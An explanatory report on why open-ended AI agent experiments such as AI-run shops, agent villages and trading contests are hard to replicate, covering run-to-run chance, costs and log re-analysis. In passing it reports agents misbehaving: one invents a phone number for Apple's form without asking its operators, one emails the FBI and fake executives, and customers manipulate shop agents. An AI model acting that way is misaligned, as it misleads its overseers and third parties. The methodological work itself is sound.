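# Replicating open-ended AI agent experiments across runs, labs and model generations

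## What it takes to repeat an open-ended agent experiment

In an open-ended agent experiment, an AI agent pursues a broad goal for days or longer, with no single correct answer and few or no fixed steps. The agent combines a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with software that lets it take actions such as sending an email, placing an order or pressing a button in a game. These experiments have drawn wide public attention since 2025, but most of the well-known ones rest on a single run, meaning one complete execution from the starting conditions to the end. Researchers in other fields use replication, which means repeating a study, to check that its result wasn't due to chance. Replication is harder when an agent runs a real shop or trades on a real market, because the customers and the market change between runs.

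AI-run shops put an agent in charge of a small business with stock, suppliers and paying customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, run a store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The store was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout.

Trading contests give several models the same money and instructions and let them trade. The startup Nof1 ran one called Alpha Arena and described its design in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. In the first season, six models received $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrency derivatives on a live exchange without human intervention.

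Agent villages and simulated societies put many agents in one shared space. In the AI Village, run by the charity AI Digest, each agent has its own computer and internet access, and the group usually gets a new goal every Monday (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). A simulated society replaces all or part of the real internet with a constructed world. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed agents with roles such as scientist and conflict mediator in a virtual town where they could vote on rules, and ran it for fifteen days.

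In long game runs, a model plays one video game for weeks. David Hershey of Anthropic leads Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Claude plays *Pokémon Red* live on Twitch. Hershey told Engadget that the aim was to see how Claude handles very long tasks.

### The parts of a run

In a fictional example, a university library opens a snack shop and puts an AI agent in charge for thirty days. The agent starts with $500, sets prices, orders stock from a wholesaler by email and answers customers in a chat window. On day 12 a delivery arrives three days late. The agent writes in its notes that the wholesaler is unreliable and stops reordering. The shelves are empty for a week, but the shop still ends the month with a $140 profit. People will quote the profit and the odd reaction to the late delivery, and both depend on the same six factors: model, scaffold, instructions, environment, counterparties and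 chance.

The **model** is the trained system that reads text and produces the next action. Another model might have written to a new wholesaler on day 12, or never noted the delay at all. In a later round of Alpha Arena, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Naming the model is not enough to repeat an experiment, because companies host most leading models on their own servers and can change them. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, warns in its reproducibility statement that exact figures may vary for this reason. Researchers therefore try to name a model snapshot, a fixed and dated version, but the company can withdraw that too. The AI Village has lost agents this way.

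The **scaffold**, or harness, is the software around the model. Anthropic's engineers define it as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, managing calls to tools and returning results. Over a month, the scaffold matters most for memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, so something has to determine which text it sees. After every 40 actions, the AI Village's scaffold prompts an agent to write down whatever it should keep, and the agent then starts a new session with those notes. In the library, the remark about the unreliable wholesaler persisted long after the late delivery because it was in the notes. A scaffold that trimmed the notes weekly might have dropped the remark, and the orders might have resumed.

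The general effect of scaffolds is less clear. Anthropic reports a substantial effect on long coding jobs. But in the Village, Binksmith and colleagues ran two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in different general-purpose scaffolds for four months and noticed no major difference in competence. The comparison was informal, and Binksmith expects a scaffold with tools for one domain to do better in that domain. The Pokémon project has such tools, including, according to Futurism, a pathfinding aid and direct readings of the player's coordinates from the game's memory.

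**Instructions** affect the result through both what they ask for and how they are worded. A pause in ordering looks prudent if the library asked for maximum profit, but is a failure if it asked for full shelves. Nof1 found its traders highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in the prompt. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), a proposal for documenting simulations with language models, cites a test that gave agents the same character description as prose, a bullet list or a table. Changing the layout moved the agents' cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points with one model, but by about one point with another, DeepSeek-V3. Because the effect of wording depends on the model, researchers cannot measure it once and subtract it from every later study.

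The **environment** is what the agent acts on, including the till, the shelves, the wholesaler's price list and the exam calendar that fills the library in May. Experimenters can freeze some of this when the environment is software. For example, Emergence World takes in live weather and news, but Akkil and colleagues note that an operator can switch them off so that repeated runs have identical conditions. Experimenters can't do the same with a real library's exam calendar.

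**Counterparties** are the people or other agents the agent deals with. Unlike the rest of the environment, they respond to the agent, and some behave differently because they are dealing with an AI. Project Vend's customers were Anthropic employees, whom Anthropic called "not entirely typical customers", and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without the agent being told. The library's students might buy crisps as usual, or they might try to talk the agent into giving them away.

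**Chance** is whatever differs when everything else stays the same. A language model usually draws each word at random from a range of likely ones, so a slightly different email on day 3 can lead to a different order on day 4, and every later decision builds on that. In software, experimenters can isolate this effect with seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator and determine its sequence. The protocol of *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a test of agents in the game Minecraft, keeps the seed of the game world constant and repeats each comparison with five different agent seeds, so the variation between repeats comes from the agent and not from the terrain. A physical shop has no seed, so its owners cannot tell how much of the $140 came from the agent's random draws and how much from who happened to walk past.

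Some of these parts probably deserve more attention than others. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether simulated societies reproduce effects found in earlier research. Success varied with the model and the wording of the prompt, but neither the number of simulated people nor extra background information made a significant difference.

### Kinds of repeat

A direct replication is a new run that keeps every feature of the setup that researchers think matters to the result. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a deliberately different setup, and scientists disagree about how much it can prove. In an independent replication, people other than the original experimenters repeat the experiment. Log re-analysis involves no new run. Researchers check a study's claims against its published records, which ideally include both the transcript of what the model read and wrote and the final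 state of the environment. These can differ, and Anthropic's engineers give the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked when the airline's database may hold no reservation.

If a second university obtained the library shop's code, instructions and model snapshot and ran the shop in its own library for thirty days, that would be a direct and independent replication. If the first library ran the shop again, the replication would be direct but not independent. A business school that suspects late deliveries disrupt AI shopkeepers in general might test the idea on a simulated flower stall, using a different model and a supplier that delivers every fifth order late. That would be a conceptual replication. A doctoral student might download the library's messages and till records and discover that the agent had stopped reordering two days before the delivery ran late. This log re-analysis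 would refute the study's headline finding without running the agent again.

Suppose a lab wants to run a direct replication but has only the written report. The original model snapshot is no longer available, so the lab uses the model's successor and rebuilds the scaffold from the description. Whether this still counts as a direct replication depends on the original claim. If the claim was that this particular model mishandles delays, the lab has changed the thing under test. If the claim was about AI shopkeepers in general, the exact model may not matter, and the replication may still count as direct if the rebuilt scaffold matches the original.

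Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 agents repeatedly choose between two letters and score points when they match a partner. The original instructions ask the model to forecast a player's move as an outside observer. With that instruction, 35% of twenty runs settled on the letter that single agents tended to favour when questioned directly. When the researchers addressed the model as the player instead, all twenty runs settled on that letter, about three times as fast. The other variants, each a defensible reading of the original paper, gave between 30% and 55%, and twenty runs are too few to distinguish these rates from chance. Downes and colleagues had also swapped the model, so they claim only that their rebuild is this sensitive, not that the original is. They then reviewed 28 published simulations and found none that fully specified its main call to the model.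 Many attempts at direct replication from written descriptions are therefore probably unintended conceptual replications.

### Two words with opposite meanings

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question but each collect their own data. Many fields now recognise this distinction.

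Running the library's code again is an attempt at replication in the 2019 sense, not reproduction, because each run generates new data. This is true even for the original team using its original files. To reproduce the study, a researcher would recompute the $140 from the till records. Log re-analysis includes that step, and can also check whether the records support the experimenters' account of them.

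Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, use the word the other way round. For them, published logs make "replicability" possible because outsiders can verify the analysis, while the runs themselves remain hard to "reproduce". Their usage has precedent, since the National Academies found that disciplines had adopted opposing definitions, and that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, had in 2016 tied "replicability" to the use of the original author's materials. Readers who see an agent study called replicable should check whether anyone ran the agent again.

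### Another run, another lab, a later model

Repeating a run with the same people and setup shows how much of the outcome came from chance and temporary circumstances. If the library repeats its month and makes $35 instead of $140, its two runs differ by $105. If the second university's shop then makes $90, the $50 gap between it and the library's first run is no evidence of a difference between the universities. Kapoor and colleagues similarly note that variation between runs can exceed the differences between agents.

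Some studies can hardly be repeated. Kozobarich, who followed the AI Village as an outside observer, describes its growth from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day. A true second run would need the internet as it was in April 2025 and models that their makers have since shut down.

Repeating an experiment in another lab tests whether the finding depends on the people who first got it. Experimenters make many small choices that never appear in the written report, such as when to restart a stuck agent or whether to correct a misunderstanding. The AI Village's staff typically send one message to launch a goal and perhaps one to four more during the week to steer the agents. Another team using the same software would step in at different moments.

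Running the test on a later model shows whether the finding is specific to one model or holds for AI agents more widely, and whether it has changed with newer models. This is closer to what the National Academies call generalisability, meaning whether a result holds in a context different from the original. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, lists model families, model versions, prompts and tasks among the things a claim has to generalise across. A clean comparison changes only the model. Akkil and colleagues did this with parallel towns that shared roles and starting conditions, although their models were contemporaries, not successive generations. In other experiments, the model seldom changes alone. After the first phase of Project Vend, Andon Labs gave the shop agent better tools, so any later phase has a different scaffold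 from the first, whichever model it uses.

### What counts as the same result

The National Academies advise researchers to specify, before comparing two results, which attribute of the earlier one interests them: its direction, its size, or whether it passes some threshold. Most claims about agents call for one of four standards. The repeat can match the exact figure, the ranking of several agents, the direction (profit or loss, more or less), or the kind of behaviour. To see how a repeat can meet one standard and fail another, suppose the library had run two shops side by side, with agents A and B, and that two repeats followed.

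| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent A after a late delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original month | $140 profit | $60 loss | Stops reordering |
| Same library, next month | $35 profit | $210 loss | Stops reordering |
| Second university | $90 profit | $120 profit | Finds another wholesaler |

The library's second month reproduced everything except the exact figures, which were far off. Whether the second university's shop replicated the original result depends on the claim being tested. Agent A made a profit again, but the other agent did better this time, and the strange reaction to late deliveries did not recur.

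It is seldom sensible to expect an open-ended run to reproduce an exact figure. The workable standard is whether two figures are close, given how much such figures vary. Matching only the kind of behaviour is the loosest standard and the easiest to abuse. "The agent handles setbacks badly" would fit almost any month in any shop, whereas a repeat could contradict "the agent stops reordering for a week after a late delivery". Much depends on whether the experimenters wrote the description before they saw the repeat.

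The share of a field's studies that count as replicated can depend heavily on the standard used. One project listed by the National Academies repeated 100 psychology studies and got a statistically significant result in 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Other researchers reanalysed the same data and counted a study as replicated if the original effect fell within the repeat's estimated margin of error. By that standard, 77% of the studies replicated.

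The committee also suggests allowing a third verdict, "indeterminate", between replication and non-replication, and warns that a repeat with wide uncertainty may not support any other. Profits from two shops that each ran for one month can only support an indeterminate verdict, since nobody knows how wide the uncertainty is. Nof1 acknowledged a similar problem in Alpha Arena, listing limited sample sizes and a short trading period among the first season's flaws. It wrote that it did not intend to name a permanent best trading model from a single run.

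## Why outsiders rarely repeat these studies

When a single run is inconclusive, it is usually the original team that repeats the experiment. A few searches of the web and preprint archives in December 2026, covering AI-run shops, agent villages and simulated societies, found no full independent replication of Project Vend or the AI Village. The searches did not cover trading contests or long game runs, and they could easily have missed a replication posted on a blog, so independent replications may exist.

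Some projects came close to being independent repeats. The Wall Street Journal let a Claude shopkeeper run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks in late 2025, but at Anthropic's invitation, according to a Journal article that To Vima republished. Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the second phase of the shop themselves, as Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025). The open-source project elizaOS rebuilt Andon Labs' simulated vending business but published no results. Downes and colleagues independently rebuilt a 24-agent simulation, but it covered only a short matching game.

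### Money and time

Kapoor and colleagues call studies of this kind open-world evaluations. The tasks are long and messy, mostly in real settings, and researchers judge them by closely reading what the agent did. The team surveyed ten such studies from February 2025 to March 2026. Reported costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to how hard the task was. The table also includes the team's own App Store test and a later study in which agents attempted AI research.

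| Experiment | Length | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the training of a small language model | Days | Under $100 |
| Office tasks at the research group Epoch AI | Hours | $20–200 a month |
| Training a model to work as a computer | Hours to days | $20–200 a month |
| Design tool built with OpenAI's Codex | About 25 hours | About $200 |
| iPhone app in the App Store | 10 days | About $1,000 |
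| Rebuild of the web framework Next.js | About a week | About $1,100 |
| Open-ended AI research | 6 days | Up to $3,000 in model use per run |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | About $20,000 |
| Cursor's web browser | 1 week | $10,000–50,000 |
| AI Village | Months | About $50,000 a year |
| Project Vend | Weeks | Not disclosed |
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Weeks | Not disclosed |

Cost is a serious obstacle to repeating the expensive experiments. Five runs of the C compiler experiment would cost about $100,000. Cost is much less of a reason not to repeat the cheap ones, which a hobbyist could afford. Two of the best-known experiments have no published cost, so outsiders can't budget for a repeat.

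The App Store test shows what these studies can spend money on. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it. The agent had its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code hosting and Apple's developer programme. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to test whether an agent could handle signing certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and Apple's reviewers. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

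The run cost $991, of which $25 went to building the app and submitting it to Apple. Nearly all the rest paid for checking whether Apple had answered, which the agent did every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of every thirty. Partway through the wait, the agent, without prompting, handed the checks to subagents and kept shorter notes, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Another team could therefore repeat the test for much less than $1,000, but it would still have to wait for Apple's answer.

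Repeating a study also takes staff time. Setting up the app test took about eight person-hours and two dry runs. Judging the result can take far longer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and six days to answer it, then asked the researchers who wrote that paper to grade the result. Grading took experts days, so the team could study only two papers.

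### A venue and its people

Repeating Project Vend requires a shop and people to restock it, pay refunds and buy things. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines with more than 500 users, all in the offices of AI companies and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Andon Labs staff handled refunds by hand and helped with restocking on request. They also reviewed outgoing mail, and stopped one agent from emailing MIT to license algorithms for a customer who had pretended to have a million dollars.

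The customers are even harder to copy than the staff. Andon Labs reports that customers at every site tried to trick the agents several times on most days. One customer talked an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet into selling $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Staff and friendly customers sometimes reminded an agent that it was supposed to make a profit, and Andon Labs found that this helped. An outsider who ran the same software in a dentist's waiting room might see neither the tricks nor the reminders.

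Meanwhile, the original team keeps moving to bigger premises. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that the office vending machine had led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year, including a San Francisco shop on a three-year lease.

### Code and models that outsiders cannot get

As of May 2026, when elizaOS checked, Andon Labs had not published runnable code for Vending-Bench, its simulated version of the business. Others who report on such tests may therefore depend on the makers' numbers. For example, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page takes its results from the test's public leaderboard, which averages five runs per model.

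Partial releases are common. *Agent Island* (2026) studies a game in which models make pitches and vote one another out. The paper's team published the logs of 999 games among 49 models, along with the code for analysing them. Outsiders can therefore recompute the rankings, but they can't run new games with the same software until the team releases it, which it plans to do after peer review. Akkil and colleagues published the prompts, configuration and logs of their virtual towns, but an exact repeat still depends on AI companies keeping the same model snapshots available. Where a company retires a snapshot, Akkil and colleagues name the closest successor.

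A much smaller experiment shows how well a repeat can work without these obstacles. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short sums and a storage space that looked private but was shared. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation. A second researcher from the same group rebuilt everything from a written protocol without seeing the original system or its results. The main pattern recurred, although one model's rate was 28 percentage points lower. The group later deleted a single sentence telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting. In both versions, the number of runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accessed another agent's entries then fell from 50 out of 50 to 1 out of 50. Each agent had at most twenty steps, so the researchers could run every condition fifty times. A month-long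 shop experiment has no protocol that short, and a stray sentence in its instructions could matter just as much.

### Platform rules and liability

Kapoor and colleagues needed Apple to cooperate with their experiment, or at least tolerate it. Apple's software blocks an agent from clicking through two-factor login prompts, so a person had to do it. The team ended its dry runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's review queue, and told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, since spammers could use the same method. Each extra run would give Apple's reviewers another test app, and twenty runs would begin to look like the spam the team had warned about.

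Outside testers may break an AI company's terms of service, particularly if they probe for unsafe behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask developers to offer legal safe harbours, which are promises not to act against good-faith evaluators.

These studies are also harder to repeat when agents contact or sell to real people. The OECD's incident database entry *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) has an AI-generated summary, which does not represent the OECD's official view, listing illegal offers and losses of more than $1,000. Anthropic and Andon Labs could absorb that, but a university department would have to ask its lawyers before running a similar trial. Rules can also tighten after an incident or a complaint, which changes the experiment. Agents in the AI Village once tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, but Kozobarich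 observed that they had rules against cold-contacting people by the time they raised money for Doctors Without Borders. Anyone who repeated an earlier fundraiser under the later rules would be testing a different setup.

### Little credit for an old model

The evidence for this last barrier is indirect, since nobody seems to have asked researchers why they don't repeat agent studies, but models do change quickly. The App Store test used Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026. By August the same project was using Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol for its research study and planning follow-ups with Opus 5 and Fable 5. A group that spent the summer repeating the app test would have published a result about a model that its readers had stopped using. The project itself planned to run a new task every one or two months rather than repeat the old one.

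Donors may have similar preferences. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, guessed that funders should give the Village $4 million a year and pledged $100,000 himself. His pledge would pay for two years at the rate in the table. He was arguing for expanding the original, and it is hard to imagine anyone making the same appeal for a second village with last year's agents.

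Outsiders do sometimes check a result when a headline annoys them. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, presented a web browser that hundreds of agents had written in a week. A programmer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) went through the published code and reported, in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, finding no version among roughly the last hundred that compiled cleanly. The programmer then spent three days with a single agent and produced a 20,000-line browser that worked when the software developer Simon Willison tried it. Cursor's version had about 1.6 million lines, according to Willison (2026) in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. The Cursor engineer behind the project said, in remarks Willison also published, that the aim had been to watch how agents behave, and never to make a usable browser.

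This independent test used a different setup to examine a different claim. It shows that building a simple browser doesn't require a swarm, but not whether Cursor's swarm would organise itself the same way again. Most of the surveyed studies got less scrutiny. Kapoor and colleagues found that often only the experimenters wrote up the results, with little independent checking.

### What published logs allow

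An outsider who can't repeat a run may still be able to check it by re-analyzing its logs. This costs far less than new runs, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, and it can overturn a result. They examined the logs of a simulated airline help desk and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the test to understate, by nearly 50%, how often agents could solve the same task five times out of five.

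In the App Store test, Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent invented one instead of asking its operators. Apple approved the app anyway, so the made-up number shows up in the logs but not in the outcome. Kapoor and colleagues discovered it only on later review, and released the full logs so that others could look for similar episodes.

The most ambitious log re-analysis so far concerns Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. For *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) collected 226,938 posts from the first fourteen days and analyzed their timing. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at a steady rhythm, which a person prompting it will disturb. Li measured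 this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (a value below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (a value above 1). None of the six viral episodes Li examined began with a clearly autonomous account. Four traced back to accounts with signs of human involvement, the platform's design had prompted one, and the last was mixed.

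The strength of this evidence depends on the timing measure. Li checked it against a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agent in again, and the irregular accounts came back first. That supports the idea that those accounts had attentive owners, but an attentive owner may not have written the posts. Li also scored posts for promotional language and similar signs of human prompting, and these scores had no significant association with the timing classes. Li takes this to mean that the two measures capture different kinds of influence, but it could equally mean that one of them measures influence poorly. Still, the re-analysis greatly weakens the headline finding of spontaneous machine religion, and it didn't require running a second Moltbook.

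Logs have limits even as a record. An agent's instructions come partly from the test, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's maker, so it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. A long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and no reviewer will catch everything in them. Some logs stay private for good reasons. Kirgis and colleagues did not release one set of logs from their research study because it would have revealed a paper that was not yet public.

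The AI Village offers researchers, on request, a nearly complete export of more than a year of events, screenshots, chats and agent memories. Researchers could use it to check whether an agent really sent the emails it claimed to have sent, but not to find out how the recipients would have answered a better email. The log contains only responses to what the agent did, so they no longer apply once a new run departs from the old one, perhaps with its first message. A new run needs access to a running model and an environment that can respond to it, which the export doesn't provide.

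### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues propose six practices for people who run these studies:

1. State which ability the study measures and what would follow from success. Readers argued over the C compiler partly because some saw a test of long, independent work and others saw a product.
2. Let people step in when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test, and record when, why and how they did.
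3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Have another agent watch the run as it happens, to catch things like the invented phone number sooner.
5. Do dry runs first, to find faults in the scaffold before they spoil the result.
6. Report the cost, because agents often do better with a larger budget.

Almost every study in the survey lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or a joint account of cost and capability. The recommendations would make a study much easier to check, but they would help less with repeating it, because they don't include releasing runnable code or doing a second run.

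### What one run can support

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are easy to dismiss as unscientific, because each has a sample of one and no standard form. They don't dispute these weaknesses, and they list seven. Runs are hard to reproduce, and results from different groups may not be comparable. A few runs are not enough to rank agents, and an agent's best result reveals little about its reliability. Judging the work takes experts, log analysis misses things, and human help makes it unclear what the agent achieved. The internet also keeps changing, so a test repeated a year later runs under different conditions.

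Kapoor and colleagues begin their defence by arguing that standardization is part of the reason benchmarks miss real conditions. A task precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough for a company to train on, and the designer usually has to strip out the login prompts and slow reviewers that make real work hard. This is a good argument for realistic tasks, but not for running them only once. They justify single runs by cost and by their aim of giving early warning of what agents can do under favourable conditions, for which one success is enough.

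They are right about that narrow claim. An agent got an app into the App Store with one avoidable intervention, and later failures could not change that. An honest record of the run matters more for this claim than a repeat. The number of attempts also matters, because a developer who tries fifty times and publishes the one success has shown something much weaker. Kapoor and colleagues disclosed their two dry runs, neither of which reached submission.

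A single run cannot show how often something happens. An agent that always succeeds will succeed on its first attempt, but a first-attempt success would not be very surprising from an agent that succeeds one time in five. A single run is also a poor basis for claims about exact amounts, as the $991 shows. Kapoor and colleagues themselves acknowledge that it cannot support rankings.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a failed run may reflect a poor scaffold or bad luck. In the research study, the original authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the two tasks with a different model, using the scaffold built by that model's developer, and saw nearly all the same faults, including giving up early on ambitious ideas and leaving much of the budget unspent. Together, these results are much better evidence than a single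 failure, but an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. The stronger evidence is how far short the papers fell and how similar the faults were.

Claims about causes suffer most when nobody repeats a study. Kapoor and colleagues' logs show that their agent made up a phone number. They had told it that it was under evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, and they suspect that this encouraged the fabrication. To find out, somebody would have to run the test several more times with those instructions and several times without them.

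## Chance differences between runs of the same setup

The number of runs researchers need depends on how much results vary between runs of the same setup. This variation is unknown for most of the famous agent experiments, but a few groups have measured it by repeating an identical setup five, ten or 52 times.

### How two identical runs come apart

For each token it writes, a language model computes a score for every candidate in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Software called a decoder turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

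p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, "search" with a score of 2 and "check" with a score of 1. The decoder picks "search" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, without sampling.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how such a draw affects the rest of an agent's run. The scaffold reads the model's text as an action, carries it out and adds the result to what the model reads next. A different token usually changes a phrase in a chatbot's reply, but it can lead a customer-service agent to pass a complaint to a human instead of asking the customer a question, and the rest of the run then follows from that action. A researcher who fixes the seed, the model, its input, the decoder and the computing environment can replay the draw exactly. But fixing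 the seed doesn't prevent a web page from changing or a supplier's server from timing out.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove chance on most servers. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. AI companies process many customers' requests together in batches, and according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the software chooses its order of addition to suit the shape of the batch. Other customers' requests that arrive at the same time can therefore change the last digits of the model's scores for possible next tokens. This can change which token the model picks when the top two are nearly tied, but not when one is well ahead.

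Whoever runs the servers can fix the problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies batching as a primary cause of the variation and describes rewritten low-level code that gives bit-for-bit identical output regardless of the batch. Researchers who rent access to a hosted model have to use whatever code the provider runs.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's results vary between runs. They built six agents from three models and two scaffolds, and ran each on the same 500 real programming problems ten times at the usual temperature and ten times at zero. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst runs. The spread was no smaller at temperature zero, even for the two models that the team ran on its own installation.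 Zero temperature only delayed the point where runs first differed, which for one model, DeepSWE, moved from the fifth token to the 56th in the median pair of runs. Zero temperature also cut that agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a researcher who chooses it for repeatability may be testing a weaker agent.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. From the 94th, one agent planned to search for a particular piece of code and the other planned to check the source code generally. The first agent then searched a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

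Bjarnason and colleagues used scaffolds that keep the full record of a run in the model's context. On longer jobs, an agent often has to rely on its notes alone, and nothing in a note shows that the agent might have written something different. If the decoder had sampled a milder phrase for the library agent's note about its wholesaler, the agent might have reordered the next morning.

Runs that differ in wording can still reach the same result, however. If DeepSWE in its better scaffold had the same 34.4% chance on every problem, it would solve about 88% of problems at least once in five tries and under 1% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. An agent nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others, and chance decides the rest. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, found something similar when two cheaper agents each tried 80 worlds three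 times. After a successful first attempt, a further attempt succeeded in 49 of 70 cases (70%). After a failed first attempt, a further attempt succeeded in 16 of 250 (6%).

### The original Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs gave an agent a vending business designed to run for months of simulated time. The agent had $500, a machine with twelve slots and a $2 daily fee. It searched for wholesalers, ordered by email, set prices and sent a sub-agent to fill the machine. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determined sales from price, season, weather and variety, with some random noise. Chance therefore entered through the customers and suppliers as well as through the agent. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. It ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for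 ten days in a row. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. One person also did the task once, through a chat window, for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 |
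| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 108 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 0 |

Sonnet's average combines two very different kinds of run. Three of its five runs ended with more than the starting $500 and two did not. Since no run ended below $476, the three successful runs must have averaged about $3,375, four times the human's result. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a more extreme case. Four of its runs failed within days without a sale, so the fifth must have ended with at least $859. A researcher who ran that model only once might have reported that it outperformed the human, but would have been four times as likely to report that it sold nothing.

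Most failures began when the agent told its sub-agent to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email. The goods arrived later in the day, so the sub-agent returned an error. Instead of trying again that afternoon, the agent in the shortest Sonnet run emailed imaginary executives, announced that the business had closed and, when the $2 fee continued, wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. In the worst o3-mini run, the agent made the same mistake and later began typing its commands as ordinary text, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date of an old email, restocked and made some sales.

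Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents' limited memory explained why sales stopped, and found little evidence that it did. The agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, plus whatever it chose to save. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that window filled. Across the nine models, the day the window filled and the day sales stopped were barely correlated (0.17).

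The human baseline has the best worst run in the table, but this is weak evidence because the person did only one run, while each model's worst is the lowest of five. Backlund and Petersson point this out, but they still expected a person's results to vary much less, partly because their participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played. That may well be right, but it is one person's opinion of their own performance. The test supports the claim that Sonnet sometimes greatly outperformed this person, but it is little evidence about people in general. These models are long out of date, and a successor, Vending-Bench 2, now tests newer ones.

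### How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs needed to compare two agents depends on the spread and on the size of the difference. Suppose each agent runs n times and its results have a standard deviation of σ, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. The gap between the two averages then has a typical chance error of σ × √(2/n). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. To achieve that, the true difference, Δ, has to be about 2.8 times the chance error. Solving for n gives

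n ≈ 16 × (σ / Δ)²

If the library's shop makes $100 a month on average with a standard deviation of $50, then finding out whether another model would make $120 takes 16 × (50/20)² = 100 months per model. Running the 200 months one after the other would take more than 16 years. Large differences take far fewer runs to detect, and one that is twice the standard deviation needs only four runs per agent.

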